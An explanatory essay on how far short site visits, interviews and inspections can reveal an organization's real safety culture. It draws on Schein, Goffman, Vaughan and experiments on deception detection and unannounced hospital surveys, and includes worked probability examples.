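# How much short site visits reveal about an organization's real safety culture

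## What safety culture is and how visitors try to assess it

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how an organization treats risk when nobody is checking. *Safety Culture* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2017) recounts how investigators and researchers have blamed weak safety cultures for the Challenger explosion, the Texas City refinery fire and the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Regulators, accreditors and consultants therefore try to assess an organization's safety culture before an accident happens, often with only a short site visit of a few hours to a few weeks.

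Specialists disagree about whether that is enough. Kello (2018) is optimistic in *How I quickly assess safety cultures*. He is an industrial psychologist who advises companies, and he tours a plant with a manager or supervisor. He notes whether anyone gave him a safety briefing, whether the work areas are clean, whether the machines have guards, and whether his host wears the required protective gear. He also watches how workers behave when the boss walks up. If he can talk to three or four employees as well, including some hourly workers, he thinks he has a pretty good view of the culture. He writes that his first impression is accurate "the vast majority of the time".

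*Safety Culture Measurement, Metrics, and Benchmarking*, a guidance sheet from the Construction Safety Research Alliance, a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, takes the opposite view. It says that researchers would need to immerse themselves in an organization for "months, if not years" to measure its culture scientifically, and concedes that this is impractical. Adding up counts of policies, training records and leadership visits does not help, because the total is not the culture.

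Kello relies on his own experience, and he compares his first impressions with his later ones, not with what went on to happen at the plants. He reasonably distrusts accident figures, because an unsafe site can go a long time without an accident, but that leaves little to check his judgement against. He also admits that on a typical visit he cannot observe what he calls the secondary markers: whether workers stop a colleague from doing something dangerous, whether they discuss near misses openly, and whether managers fix hazards quickly. Those habits are most of what "safety culture" means. The Alliance is discussing what it would take to measure a culture properly, but an inspector who only wants to know whether a site is dangerous might need less.

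### Where the term came from

The phrase "safety culture" dates from 1986, when expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported on the Chernobyl disaster. They traced the root cause to the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture", but as Reiman and Rollenhagen point out, they hardly explained what that was. Since the report focused on broken procedures, a reader could take it to mean following the rules. The advisers revised their account in 1992. The chief engineer had approved some of the supposed violations, which were part of the test procedure, and in other cases the operators had no procedure to follow. The advisers now gave more weight to poor communication between designers, operators and regulators, and to a failure to learn from earlier accidents. An assessor who equated safety culture with following procedures would have missed much of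 what was wrong at Chernobyl.

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives nuclear safety issues overriding priority and the attention their significance warrants. The report accepts that attitudes are intangible, but says they produce tangible signs that an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. Every site visit depends on that inference. The report also warns that people at nuclear plants will read its description of a good culture and reply that they already do all this.

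Safety climate is a narrower and slightly older idea. It means what employees say at a given moment about how much safety matters, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first study of it in 1980. Climate can change quickly and people are more conscious of it, while culture lasts longer and is harder for its members to put into words.

Safety climate has a better record than safety culture as a quantitative measure. In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell of the Alliance call climate the only validated predictor of safety performance in this area, but they also insist that climate surveys measure only workers' opinions. They would drop the term "safety culture" from safety science and study its parts one by one.

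### What a visitor can see

Most assessors who use a theory of culture use that of Edgar Schein, an organizational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Three Levels of Culture*, Schein (2010) divided culture into levels according to how visible each is to an observer. Artefacts are what a person can see and hear on arrival, such as equipment, signs, documents and behaviour. Espoused values are what people say they believe. Basic assumptions are beliefs that a group has held for so long that its members no longer notice them. Schein considered these assumptions to be the culture itself.

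An example from Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, illustrates all three. Crews in New York had to wear safety glasses when they worked down manholes. The artefacts are the glasses and the sight of workers with or without them. The espoused value is that safety comes first and everyone follows the rule, which is what a manager would tell a visitor. On a hot day, the glasses steamed up and the workers took them off so they could see what they were doing. The underlying assumption was that workers could break a rule when it stopped them doing the job.

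A visitor on a cool day would probably have seen every worker wearing glasses and left satisfied, while a visitor in a heatwave would have seen workers without them and might have blamed carelessness. Both conclusions would have been mistaken, the second because workers who cannot see through their glasses are hardly safer wearing them. *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (IAEA, 2002) describes artefacts as the easiest level of culture to observe and the hardest to interpret. Visitors can see artefacts directly and ask about espoused values, but they can infer assumptions mainly from mismatches between the two, as when a company declares safety its priority and its employees take risks to meet production targets. People who stay longer notice more of these mismatches.

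Schein argues that even a researcher who has spent a long time in an organization still has to ask groups of people why they do what they do. He recommends a method that the consultant Steve Simon has used with union members. Simon asks a group of workers to name some important rules of the job, then asks whether it is ever all right to break them. They invariably give examples. He asks why it is all right in one of those cases, and the answers reveal the underlying assumption. A visitor can use this method without spending a year on site, provided that workers will tell a stranger when they break the rules.

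An organization may also have more than one safety culture. Schein distinguished the outlooks of executives, who watch costs and injury statistics; engineers, who want more safety devices than the budget allows; and operators, who cope with whatever goes wrong each day. *Beyond Compliance*, the National Academies' guide for the American offshore oil industry, warns that people higher in an organization tend to view its safety culture more favorably, because bad news does not easily reach them. A visitor who spends the day with managers will therefore hear the more favorable view.

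### A visit, step by step

The offshore industry in the Gulf of Mexico has unusually explicit instructions for this kind of visit. Lamar University, the University of Houston and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets safety standards for ships and rigs, wrote them together. Lamar University's *Offshore Safety Culture Toolkit* gives the full procedure. Lamar University's *Job Aid*, a summary for use in the field, covers the walk round the site.

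The assessors agree on a date with the site, preferably several months ahead, so that the right staff are there and the visit does not coincide with a planned shutdown. They meet the managers, explain that the assessment is not a compliance audit, and ask them not to prepare for it. However, they may give the site the scoring spreadsheet in advance. Managers who have it know both the date and the items to be scored, so they could prepare anyway.

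The team times its visit to sit in on at least one routine safety meeting and watch what people discuss and who takes part. The walk takes two to three hours per facility according to the summary, or two to four according to the full toolkit. One tip is to see one of the oldest units and one of the newest, since an ageing and less profitable unit may get less money and attention. Someone from the facility usually joins them to answer questions. The assessors look at the safety briefing, housekeeping, the state of the equipment and how people work. They take photographs where the site allows, and talk informally to workers if there is time.

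Longer interviews are a separate exercise, but the team can do them on the same trip. Lamar University suggests 20 interviews at a site with fewer than 100 people, 33 at a medium-sized site and 45 at a site with more than 500, but does not claim that these numbers are statistically representative. Each interview takes 30 to 45 minutes, mostly one to one and in private. The script covers nine themes, including leadership and the freedom to raise concerns. This is too much for one interview, so interviewers may divide the questions among people who do the same job. Whether the worker has seen anyone cut corners, particularly when no one is looking, comes very close to the definition of safety culture, but it is a backup question that an interviewer may never reach.

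The assessor marks each item "yes", "partial", "no" or "not applicable", and the spreadsheet converts the marks into a percentage score. Above 85% is green, 70% to 85% is yellow, and anything lower is red. "No" means that the assessor saw minimal evidence of the practice, so a good habit that nobody happened to display counts against the site. The team also decides which interview remarks were "impactful". It looks for points that several people made, or for a single important fact, such as a specialist's statement that tests of critical instruments are running late. Lamar University acknowledges that this choice is subjective. The walk ends with a discussion of the results with the site's managers.

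The two documents treat what the assessor sees on the walk as "hard" data and what workers say in surveys and interviews as mere perception. In the toolkit's example, workers complain of bad housekeeping, the visitors find the place tidy, and the assessor may then suggest ways to close the gap between perception and reality. But the visitors saw the site, where the workers spend all year, for only an afternoon, on a date the managers had known for months. It is at least as likely that someone cleaned up for the visit as that the workers were wrong.

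### How visits differ

The offshore procedure is one of many ways to arrange a visit, and most of the variation comes from a few choices, such as whether to give notice. Announcing a visit ensures that the team can meet the people it needs, but it also gives the site time to tidy up. An unannounced inspector is more likely to see an ordinary day, but may find that the only engineer who understands a problem is on leave.

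Who picks the interviewees also matters. The offshore toolkit lets the assessor agree a list of roles with the managers, choose names from an organization chart, draw people at random, or leave the selection to a representative of the facility. Whoever draws up the timetable also finds replacements for people who decline or fall ill. A site that wanted to keep its critics away from the visitors could do so easily if its representative chose the interviewees, but would find it much harder if they were drawn at random.

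According to the National Academies, workers may be reluctant to speak candidly because they fear for their jobs, expect conflict with colleagues, or doubt that anything will change. Confidentiality therefore matters, and the offshore interviewers promise not to record conversations or use names. This promise protects workers less at a small site than at a large one, because a manager at a small site can often guess who said what. Employees sometimes trust outsiders more than their own company and speak more frankly to them.

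Assessments also differ in length. The National Academies contrast ethnography, in which a researcher observes an organization from the inside, often for many months, with what they call episodic fieldwork, in which visitors combine observation, interviews and documents over a shorter stay. A visiting team has several observers who can debate what they saw, but a resident researcher is more likely to notice what everyone on site takes for granted.

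Visitors' powers and training vary too. Government inspectors of hazardous chemical plants in Europe can enforce the law, which hired consultants cannot, so people are likely to choose their words more carefully with inspectors. *Safety culture, leadership and enforcement* (Allford, Wood and colleagues) reports a survey of 252 people, conducted before a 2015 workshop for these inspectors. About 40% of them worked for regulators and a third for plant operators. Of those who answered, only 38% knew a standard British model of safety culture, and 46% knew a widely used ladder that ranks companies from "pathological" to "generative". Many of the people who judge or manage safety culture had evidently learned about it elsewhere. The Dutch inspectorate had gone further than most. Its inspectors watch staff at work as well as checking the technical systems. They also try to establish who managers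 think causes accidents, which is an assumption that no certificate would show.

### Terms for judging an assessment

Two error rates describe how accurate these visits are. The miss rate is the share of organizations with a serious problem that an assessment passes as sound. If 20 plants have a serious problem and the visitors pass 8 of them, the miss rate is 40%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound organizations in which the assessment reports a serious problem. A stricter assessor will usually have a lower miss rate but a higher false alarm rate, and being more lenient usually does the reverse.

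Overall accuracy, the measure Kello uses, can hide both. If nine in ten plants are sound, a visitor who approves every plant without inspecting it is right 90% of the time but misses every bad one.

Inter-rater reliability is how closely two assessors agree when they see the same evidence. Predictive validity is how well a rating forecasts later accidents, deaths or violations. An assessment can have high inter-rater reliability and no predictive validity. For example, two inspectors may agree perfectly that a plant's floors are clean when clean floors have no bearing on the plant's risk of an explosion.

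In 2026, outside evaluators began talking to staff and examining internal systems inside AI companies, and publishing their conclusions about how those companies handle risk. Almost nobody else has this access, so governments and the public need to know how far to trust an impression formed in a few weeks.

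## Why a short visit can miss what is wrong

Competent visitors can come away with the wrong impression even if nobody lies to them. Staff may deliberately behave better than usual during the visit. The written safety program may have little to do with the daily work. Employees may know about a problem and keep quiet, or they may be so used to it that they no longer consider it a problem. A method that overcomes one of these obstacles can be useless against another.

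### Putting on a show

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman compared ordinary work to theater. People perform for an audience in what he called the front region. In the back region, or backstage, they relax and behave in ways that contradict the performance, and they normally keep the audience out. One of his examples closely resembles a site visit. Mental hospital staff who want to impress patients' relatives keep the relatives off the wards where the patients live. The staff receive them in a special visiting room with better furniture, where the patients are clean, well dressed and fairly well behaved.

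In one account of a wartime shipyard, the men in charge of each crew rushed to get everyone moving when they heard that a foreman or superintendent was coming. Workers with nothing to do threaded a pipe or tightened a bolt that was already tight. The bosses knew the work was staged, and would have taken it as disrespect if the crews had not bothered. This kind of staging is closer to good manners than to fraud, so a visitor should expect some of it at well-run sites too.

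Goffman also quotes a study in which a researcher worked as a hospital attendant. On his first day, the other attendants told him not to "get caught" striking a patient and to look busy when the supervisor came round. They told him this because he was working alongside them, whereas the supervisor could make her rounds for years without hearing it. Time on site may therefore matter less than whether the staff treat the observer as one of themselves.

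These stories show that people stage their work, but not how often staging hides a serious hazard. Goffman admits that his material ranges from respectable research to colorful memoirs. In the shipyard and on the ward, the workers were also performing for a boss whose habits they knew well. They would have had less practice performing for a stranger.

### Programs on paper

Policies and organization charts can also mislead visitors. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, policies and programs, from what people there do all day. They argued that many organizations adopt these structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect it, and not, as the usual theory held, to coordinate their work. In one of their examples, organizations took on safety programs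 and safety professionals once safety became a public issue. A company that does this looks responsible and is harder to accuse of negligence, whether or not the program prevents any accidents.

The structure an organization is expected to have often gets in the way of its work. A general rule may not suit a particular job, and two outside bodies may make incompatible demands. If managers enforced every rule, the conflicts would become obvious, and if they abandoned the rules, the organization would lose its standing. Many organizations therefore keep the structure but let people work as they see fit. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Managers leave decisions to professionals, avoid collecting figures on results, and turn inspection into a ceremony. Accreditors, government agencies and other outsiders often go along with this, accepting credentials and vague goals at face value.

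None of this requires bad faith. People in a decoupled organization may work hard behind the scenes to keep things running, and Meyer and Rowan thought the confidence such people display was "in no way fraudulent". But decoupling means that organizations in the same industry tend to have similar structures and quite different practices. If good and bad plants all have a safety committee, a visitor learns almost nothing from seeing that this plant has one.

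Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test, took no measurements of their own, and drew heavily on schools and hospitals. They expected the gap to be widest where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, and narrower in a business with a routine technology and a clear output. By their reasoning, managers of a chemical plant could control production strictly while treating safety as a formality, because a plant's safety is much harder to judge than its tonnage.

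### Employees who keep quiet

Interviews may not reveal the gap between an organization's documents and its practice, even though employees know what really happens. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management scholars at New York University, explain why in *Sounds of Silence*. They use the term "organizational silence" for a situation in which most employees know about a problem but hardly anyone mentions it to a superior, because they share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both.

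Morrison and Milliken trace this belief to senior managers, who dislike criticism, especially from below, and may assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. These managers ask for few opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees then talk to each other and draw conclusions, which can be exaggerated. If someone objects to a plan and later misses a promotion, word may spread that the objection was the reason, whether or not that is true.

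In Morrison and Milliken's interviews with working MBA students, 85% had been in situations where they felt unable to raise a concern. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* summarizes a fuller study by the same researchers and a colleague, which reports the same percentage from only 40 full-time employees. The figure cannot show how common silent organizations are, because a person who has once kept quiet at work does not necessarily work in one.

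Silence also helps explain why managers tend to have the rosier view of safety, because they may take a lack of complaints as a sign that everyone agrees.

Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence concerns what employees tell their superiors, so it may not fully apply to what they tell a visitor. It describes employees who talk freely in private. An inspector with legal powers may be able to fix problems that a manager would ignore, which gives employees one less reason to stay silent. Their fear of speaking up is harder to remove, because the visitor will usually report to the managers and then leave.

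Some of the reluctance comes from beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, rather than from conscious calculation. Psychologists call these beliefs implicit voice theories, and Knoll, Neves and colleagues studied them in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Someone who believes that an employee should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution may not mention a suspicion to an inspector, even in a private interview. Another such belief is that an employee should never embarrass the boss in front of the boss's own superiors, and someone who holds it is unlikely to contradict a manager who is standing there.

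### When nobody sees anything wrong

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff in January 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. When the joints sealed poorly, which the designers had not expected, the shuttle was not performing to specification. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers worked out the cause of each problem and applied a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to regard the O-ring trouble as an acceptable risk. Engineers warned about low temperatures before Challenger's last launch, but they lacked the data to persuade the managers.

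Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to regard a departure from its own safety rules as normal. The press and the official inquiry had blamed managers for knowingly gambling under schedule and budget pressure. According to a summary of her 1996 book by Psych Safety, an online guide to safety research, Vaughan found that nobody had broken the rules or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. In *System Effects*, she compares Challenger with Columbia, the shuttle that NASA lost in 2003 after foam debris struck it. Every mission produced anomalies on many parts, so neither Columbia's foam nor Challenger's O-rings stood out as the danger signals they seem in hindsight. AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, likens the habit to "status quo bias", in which people fit a warning into what they already believe when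 it should change their minds.

In cases of staging, decoupling and silence, somebody on site knows that something is wrong. A visitor who arrives unannounced might catch workers without their goggles, and one who promises confidentiality might persuade a frightened technician to talk. But an engineer who believes that O-ring damage is an acceptable risk will sincerely tell a visitor that the shuttle is safe, and neither a surprise visit nor a promise of confidentiality will change that answer.

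Outsiders have an advantage in noticing a hazard that insiders have come to accept as normal. In *Risk in the rules*, an interview in Times Higher Education, Vaughan contrasts what outsiders see as "objectively deviant" with how it appears to people inside. NASA's engineers openly discussed the O-ring damage in their official analyses. A visitor who compared the original specification with the flight records might have asked why a fault that was never supposed to happen kept happening. Documents may therefore be the best guide to an organization that has normalized a hazard, even though they are a poor guide to one whose written policies don't match its practice.

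But that visitor would have needed considerable technical knowledge and would have found anomalies all over the shuttle. Vaughan already knew which part had failed when she began studying the accident. Someone who reported every anomaly in 1985 would have been right about the O-rings, but most of the other reports would probably have been false alarms.

### The odds of hearing about a problem

A simple formula gives the chance that a round of interviews will bring a hidden problem to light. Let *p* be the share of staff who know about the problem, *q* the chance that someone who knows will tell the visitor, and *n* the number of interviews. Any one interview reveals the problem with probability *pq* and fails to with probability 1 − *pq*. If the interviews are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance of hearing about the problem at least once is therefore:

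1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*

Suppose that 10% of the staff know about a problem, that 30% of those would tell a visitor, and that the visitor interviews 15 people. These inputs, like those in the calculations below, are illustrative. Each interview has a 3% chance of revealing the problem, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97^15, or about 37%. The visitor would need about 76 interviews to reach 90%. The offshore toolkit recommends 20, 33 and 45 interviews for small, medium and large sites, which would give chances of about 46%, 63% and 75%.

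Even these figures are optimistic in one respect, because a single mention counts as success. A visitor who hears about a problem in only one of 15 interviews may well assume the interviewee has a grudge.

The choice of interviewees can affect what a visit finds more than the number of interviews does. If managers draw up the list and only 2% of the people on it know about a problem, the chance of hearing about it in 15 interviews falls from 37% to about 9%. If the visitors choose people likely to know, such as the maintenance crew for a suspect machine, and half of those people know, the chance rises to about 91%. Random sampling prevents managers from choosing the interviewees, but it is an inefficient way to find a problem that only a few specialists understand.

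The formula also assumes that one person's willingness to talk is unrelated to another's, but colleagues share bosses and rumors. Knoll and colleagues surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations, and asked whether they had kept quiet at work out of fear. The team people belonged to accounted for about 17% of the variation in their answers, and the organization for about 16%. Most of the variation was therefore between individuals, so even a frightened workplace probably has a few people who will talk. But fear also clusters within teams and organizations, so when one interviewee holds back, the next is more likely to do the same.

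Suppose that in half of all organizations 50% of those who know about a problem would tell a visitor, and in the other half, where people are afraid to speak, only 10% would. The average is still 30%. Fifteen interviews then have a 54% chance of uncovering the problem in an open organization and a 14% chance in a closed one. With 76 interviews, the chances rise to 98% and 53%, for an average of 76% instead of 90%. Reaching 90% in a closed organization would take about 230 interviews. If serious problems are more common where people are afraid to mention them, as seems likely, visitors are least likely to uncover problems at the sites where they are most common.

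Normalization of deviance pushes *p* toward zero because hardly anyone recognizes the problem as one. If *p* is zero, then under the formula interviews have no chance of revealing the problem, however many people the visitor talks to and however honest they are. This applies to AI companies as much as to shipyards.

### What a clean visit is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a visit should change someone's mind. Suppose that 30% of organizations of some type are seriously dysfunctional. Visitors detect the dysfunction 37% of the time, as in the first example, which means a miss rate of 63%. They also raise a false alarm at 10% of sound organizations. Measured miss rates should replace these made-up ones wherever researchers have them. Out of 1,000 organizations, the results would be:

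| Result of the visit | Dysfunctional | Sound | Total | Share dysfunctional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors raise an alarm | 111 | 70 | 181 | 61% |
| Visitors find nothing serious | 189 | 630 | 819 | 23% |
| All organizations | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% |

An alarm roughly doubles the probability of serious dysfunction, from 30% to 61%, while a clean visit lowers it only to 23%. A clean visit is weaker evidence because most dysfunctional organizations also pass. An alarm is 3.7 times as likely at a dysfunctional organization as at a sound one (37% against 10%), and a clean result is 0.7 times as likely (63% against 90%). These figures are likelihood ratios, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence at all.

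Good and bad findings would differ less in strength if visits detected more of the dysfunctional organizations. If visitors detected 90% of them and still raised false alarms at only 10% of sound ones, a clean visit would cut the probability of dysfunction from 30% to under 5%. How reassuring it is to hear "We found no serious problems" therefore depends on how likely the visit was to find them. A visitor who reports a clean result ought to say how many people the team interviewed, who chose the interviewees and what the team could not see.

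More interviews also produce more false alarms, because sound organizations employ people with grievances too. Suppose each interview at a sound organization has a 0.7% chance of producing a serious but false complaint, and the visitors treat any such complaint as an alarm. Fifteen interviews then give the 10% false alarm rate in the table, but 76 give about 41%. After 76 interviews, a clean visit would lower the probability of dysfunction to about 7%, while an alarm would raise it only to about 48%. Visitors who do many interviews therefore need to check the complaints they hear.

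### What visitors can still learn

Goffman thought that the observer usually has the advantage. He distinguished the impression a person "gives", mainly in words, from the one that person "gives off" through behavior that seems unintentional. People control their words more easily than their other behavior, so an observer can check one against the other. For example, when a guest praised the food, a crofter's wife in the Shetland Islands watched how fast he lifted his fork. Kello similarly notes how workers behave as the boss walks up.

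People can learn to manage these signs too. Some Shetlanders knew that their neighbors watched them approach the cottage and put on a friendly face well before they reached the door. But Goffman believed that people are generally better at seeing through a performance than at giving one. He did not test this, and his examples involve one person watching another, which is easier than judging a refinery.

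A visitor can also try to see the areas that staff normally keep out of view, which Goffman calls the back region. He describes filling stations where customers wandered into the stockroom, borrowed tools and watched the mechanic at work, leaving the staff almost no such area. An inspector who can walk around without an escort has a similar advantage over one who follows a planned route.

Some employees may be relieved to talk confidentially with an outsider. Morrison and Milliken describe the strain on a salesperson who hears every day that customers dislike a product but feels unable to tell anyone senior. If this relief led 60% of knowledgeable staff to speak up instead of 30%, the chance of hearing about the problem in 15 interviews would rise from 37% to about 60%.

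Ron Westrum, a sociologist who studies accidents in aviation and medicine, offers a different reason for optimism. He holds that how an organization handles information, especially bad news, is a good indicator of the rest of its culture. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide for software teams, describes his three types of organization. A pathological organization focuses on power and punishes people who bring bad news. A bureaucratic one focuses on rules and neglects those people. A generative one focuses on performance and cooperates closely. In Westrum's account, leaders create these patterns through what they reward and punish, and staff soon learn what is welcome.

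Westrum also ranks the ways an organization can respond to a sign of trouble. It can suppress the news, isolate the person who brought it, explain the problem away in public, fix the single fault, fix the same fault everywhere, or look for the underlying cause. He praises a Massachusetts hospital that checked 279 prostate biopsies and found 20 wrong diagnoses. It told the state authorities, announced an outside audit of about 6,000 more biopsies and wrote 88,000 letters to patients. A visitor can ask directly about the last thing that worried someone at the organization, whom that person told, and what happened next.

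Asking employees how their boss takes bad news avoids part of the sampling problem. Perhaps only one employee in ten knows about a corroded valve, but nearly everyone knows how the boss reacts. If 90% know and 30% of them would tell a visitor, at least one person in 15 interviews is almost certain to do so. In a frightened organization, where only 10% of those who know would tell, the chance is still about 76%, compared with 14% for the valve. Learning that the boss reacts badly would not reveal the valve, but it would give the visitor good reason to keep looking.

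Westrum's evidence that information flow predicts safety is weak. He relies mostly on case studies and concedes that systematic tests are scarce and their results mixed. He cites a comparison of eight hospital departments in which the best department for error reporting recorded about ten times as many errors as the worst. The highest counts came from departments whose supervisors encouraged openness, so staff there were probably reporting more of their mistakes rather than making more. An inspector who marked departments down for recorded errors would have penalized the open ones. But the comparison does not show that patients in the open departments were safer.

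Good information flow would not necessarily have exposed the danger of the O-rings either. Engineers reported the damage, analyzed it and discussed it with managers for years, so a visitor who asked how NASA handled bad news could have heard a convincing answer.

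## Experiments on interviews, surprise inspections and auditors' incentives

Theory can explain how a site visit might fail, but finding out how often visits fail requires measurement. In an experiment, the researcher either already knows the right answer or changes one feature of an inspection and keeps the rest the same. Most researchers have tested the parts of a visit separately, so many of the useful results come from job interviews, restaurant kitchens and textile mills rather than studies of safety culture.

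### First impressions of people

Kello's confidence in his quick tours has some support from psychology. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined studies in which people watched someone for less than five minutes and then predicted an objective outcome. Across 38 results, the correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all cases turn out well, a judge this accurate who predicts that half will is right about 70% of the time. Judges who watched for under half a minute did about as well as those who watched for four or five minutes.

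These outcomes came from social and clinical psychology, where the observed behavior can be part of the outcome being predicted. For example, the same two researchers later found that strangers' brief impressions of a teacher's warmth and enthusiasm predicted students' evaluations at the end of the semester. The students were responding to the same warmth. A plant manager's warmth is much weaker evidence of the condition of the relief valves. The comparison of shorter and longer observations also stops at five minutes, so it cannot show whether three weeks on site are better than three days. Murphy (2014), a later article on the same method, limits the claim that short and long observations are equally accurate to "some domains".

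People do much worse when they have to decide whether someone is lying. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they were only 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was false as when it was true (47% against 39%). If one statement in ten is a lie, a statement that a judge calls a lie has about a 12% chance of being one.

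In most of these experiments, half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to that proportion and to people's tendency to believe what they hear. The proportion affects accuracy because people recognize truths more often than lies. If one statement in ten were a lie, the same judges would be right about 60% of the time, while a listener who believed everything would be right 90% of the time.

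Inspectors may also suspect the wrong people. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. A technician who stumbles over an honest answer could therefore seem less truthful than a manager who gives a fluent but misleading one. Unlike the judges in these experiments, inspectors can ask for the maintenance log to check what they are told.

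### Interviews that make predictions worse

An interview can also lead people to make worse use of good information. In Dana, Dawes and Peterson's *Belief in the unstructured interview* (2013), students predicted the grades of two fellow students. They had useful background information about both, such as earlier grades, and held a free-form interview with one of them. The interviews made their predictions less accurate. In one version, the interviewee secretly gave random answers, but the interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as after a real conversation.

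Dana and colleagues suggest two reasons why interviews can mislead: interviewers can make sense of virtually anything a person says (sensemaking), and irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones (dilution). An inspector who has read about a plant's overdue repairs and then spends a pleasant hour with its manager could be prone to both. As a precaution, the inspector could write down a rating based on the plant's records before the first interview, and afterwards name the fact that justified any change.

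In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-estimated how well common hiring methods predict job performance, and structured interviews ranked first. Employers can measure performance only among the people they hired, who are more alike than the applicants were, and this makes a hiring method look less accurate than it is. Researchers correct for this, but Sackett and colleagues found that earlier corrections had often been too large. Their new estimates were typically lower by 0.10 to 0.20 on the correlation scale. Some psychologists consider the new estimates premature, although their main concern is with tests of mental ability.

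The case for structured interviews probably applies to assessing organizations too. A team that asks people at every site the same questions can at least compare their answers. The offshore toolkit's interviews are only partly structured, because different workers may get different questions. Inspectors also get less feedback than employers, who can see within a year or so whether their new employees perform well.

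However, a job interview is meant to assess the candidate, whereas a site visitor interviews a refinery technician to learn about the site. If the technician mentions that the gas detectors have been off since March, the visitor can go and check them without having to judge the technician's character. Facts like that often come out in reply to unplanned follow-up questions. Dana and colleagues' results are therefore a good reason not to rate a site based on free conversation, but a weaker reason to avoid free conversation when looking for leads. Even perfect lie detection would not expose a hazard that the staff have come to see as normal, since they would not be lying about it.

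### Arriving without notice in Denmark

Hospital accreditors usually fix the date of a survey six to twelve months ahead. Critics say this encourages hospitals to make themselves look better than usual for the survey, and many have proposed surprise visits instead. The Danish accreditation institute decided to test the idea before adopting it.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial in 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 12 hospitals to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one. They gave every hospital a date for a closing meeting with the surveyors, so all of them expected the survey in the two days before it. The survey took place then at the 11 announced hospitals, but a doctor and a nurse arrived at the other 12 about three months early.

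The surveyors gave hospital departments 16,202 ratings on 113 indicators. They found shortcomings in 4.0% of ratings at the unannounced hospitals and 3.5% at the announced ones. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 2.5), with positive values meaning that unannounced surveys found more. The researchers had expected unannounced surveys to double the rate from 5% to 10%. They also found no significant difference when they analyzed the standards most critical to patient safety separately.

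The trial was less precise than 16,202 ratings would suggest, because ratings from the same hospital tend to be similar. The researchers had planned for a correlation of 0.01 between such ratings and found one of 0.11. With an average of 704 ratings per hospital, the usual formula for the loss of information is:

1 + (704 − 1) × 0.11 ≈ 78

Dividing 16,202 by 78 gives the equivalent of about 207 independent ratings, compared with the roughly 2,000 the plan had implied. Ehlers and colleagues allowed for clustering by repeatedly resampling the 23 hospitals, but their interval is narrower than this rough calculation implies. Surprise may therefore have had a modest effect that the trial was too small to detect.

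A more serious difficulty is that the announced hospitals had little reason to prepare. The researchers had agreed to keep the results from the public and not to let them affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining about the paperwork, and managers may have decided not to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues heard rumors of this but could not confirm them. If the managers did not prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals, and similar results would be expected.

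The high scores could mean that Danish hospitals really met about 96% of the standards, or that the surveyors overlooked the same problems in both groups. Nobody checked the surveyors' ratings independently, so the trial can't show what share of problems they missed. Ehlers and colleagues knew of only one earlier comparison, an Australian pilot of short-notice surveys in two accreditation programs. Its results suggested that more organizations would fail if they had less warning.

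### Patient deaths while the inspectors are in the building

American hospitals have more to lose from an inspection. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, arrives unannounced every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week. According to AcademyHealth, an organization for health services researchers, a hospital that loses its accreditation could be censured or closed, and many hospitals train their staff in "survey readiness".

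Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these surveys as a natural experiment. Patients do not know when surveyors will come, so those admitted during a survey should resemble those admitted shortly before or after. The researchers compared 244,787 admissions during survey weeks with 1,462,339 in the three weeks before and the three weeks after, at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers older Americans.

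Of the patients admitted to hospital during a survey, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks, or about one fewer death per 550 patients. The drop was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the drop in these hospitals was 0.38 percentage points (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74).

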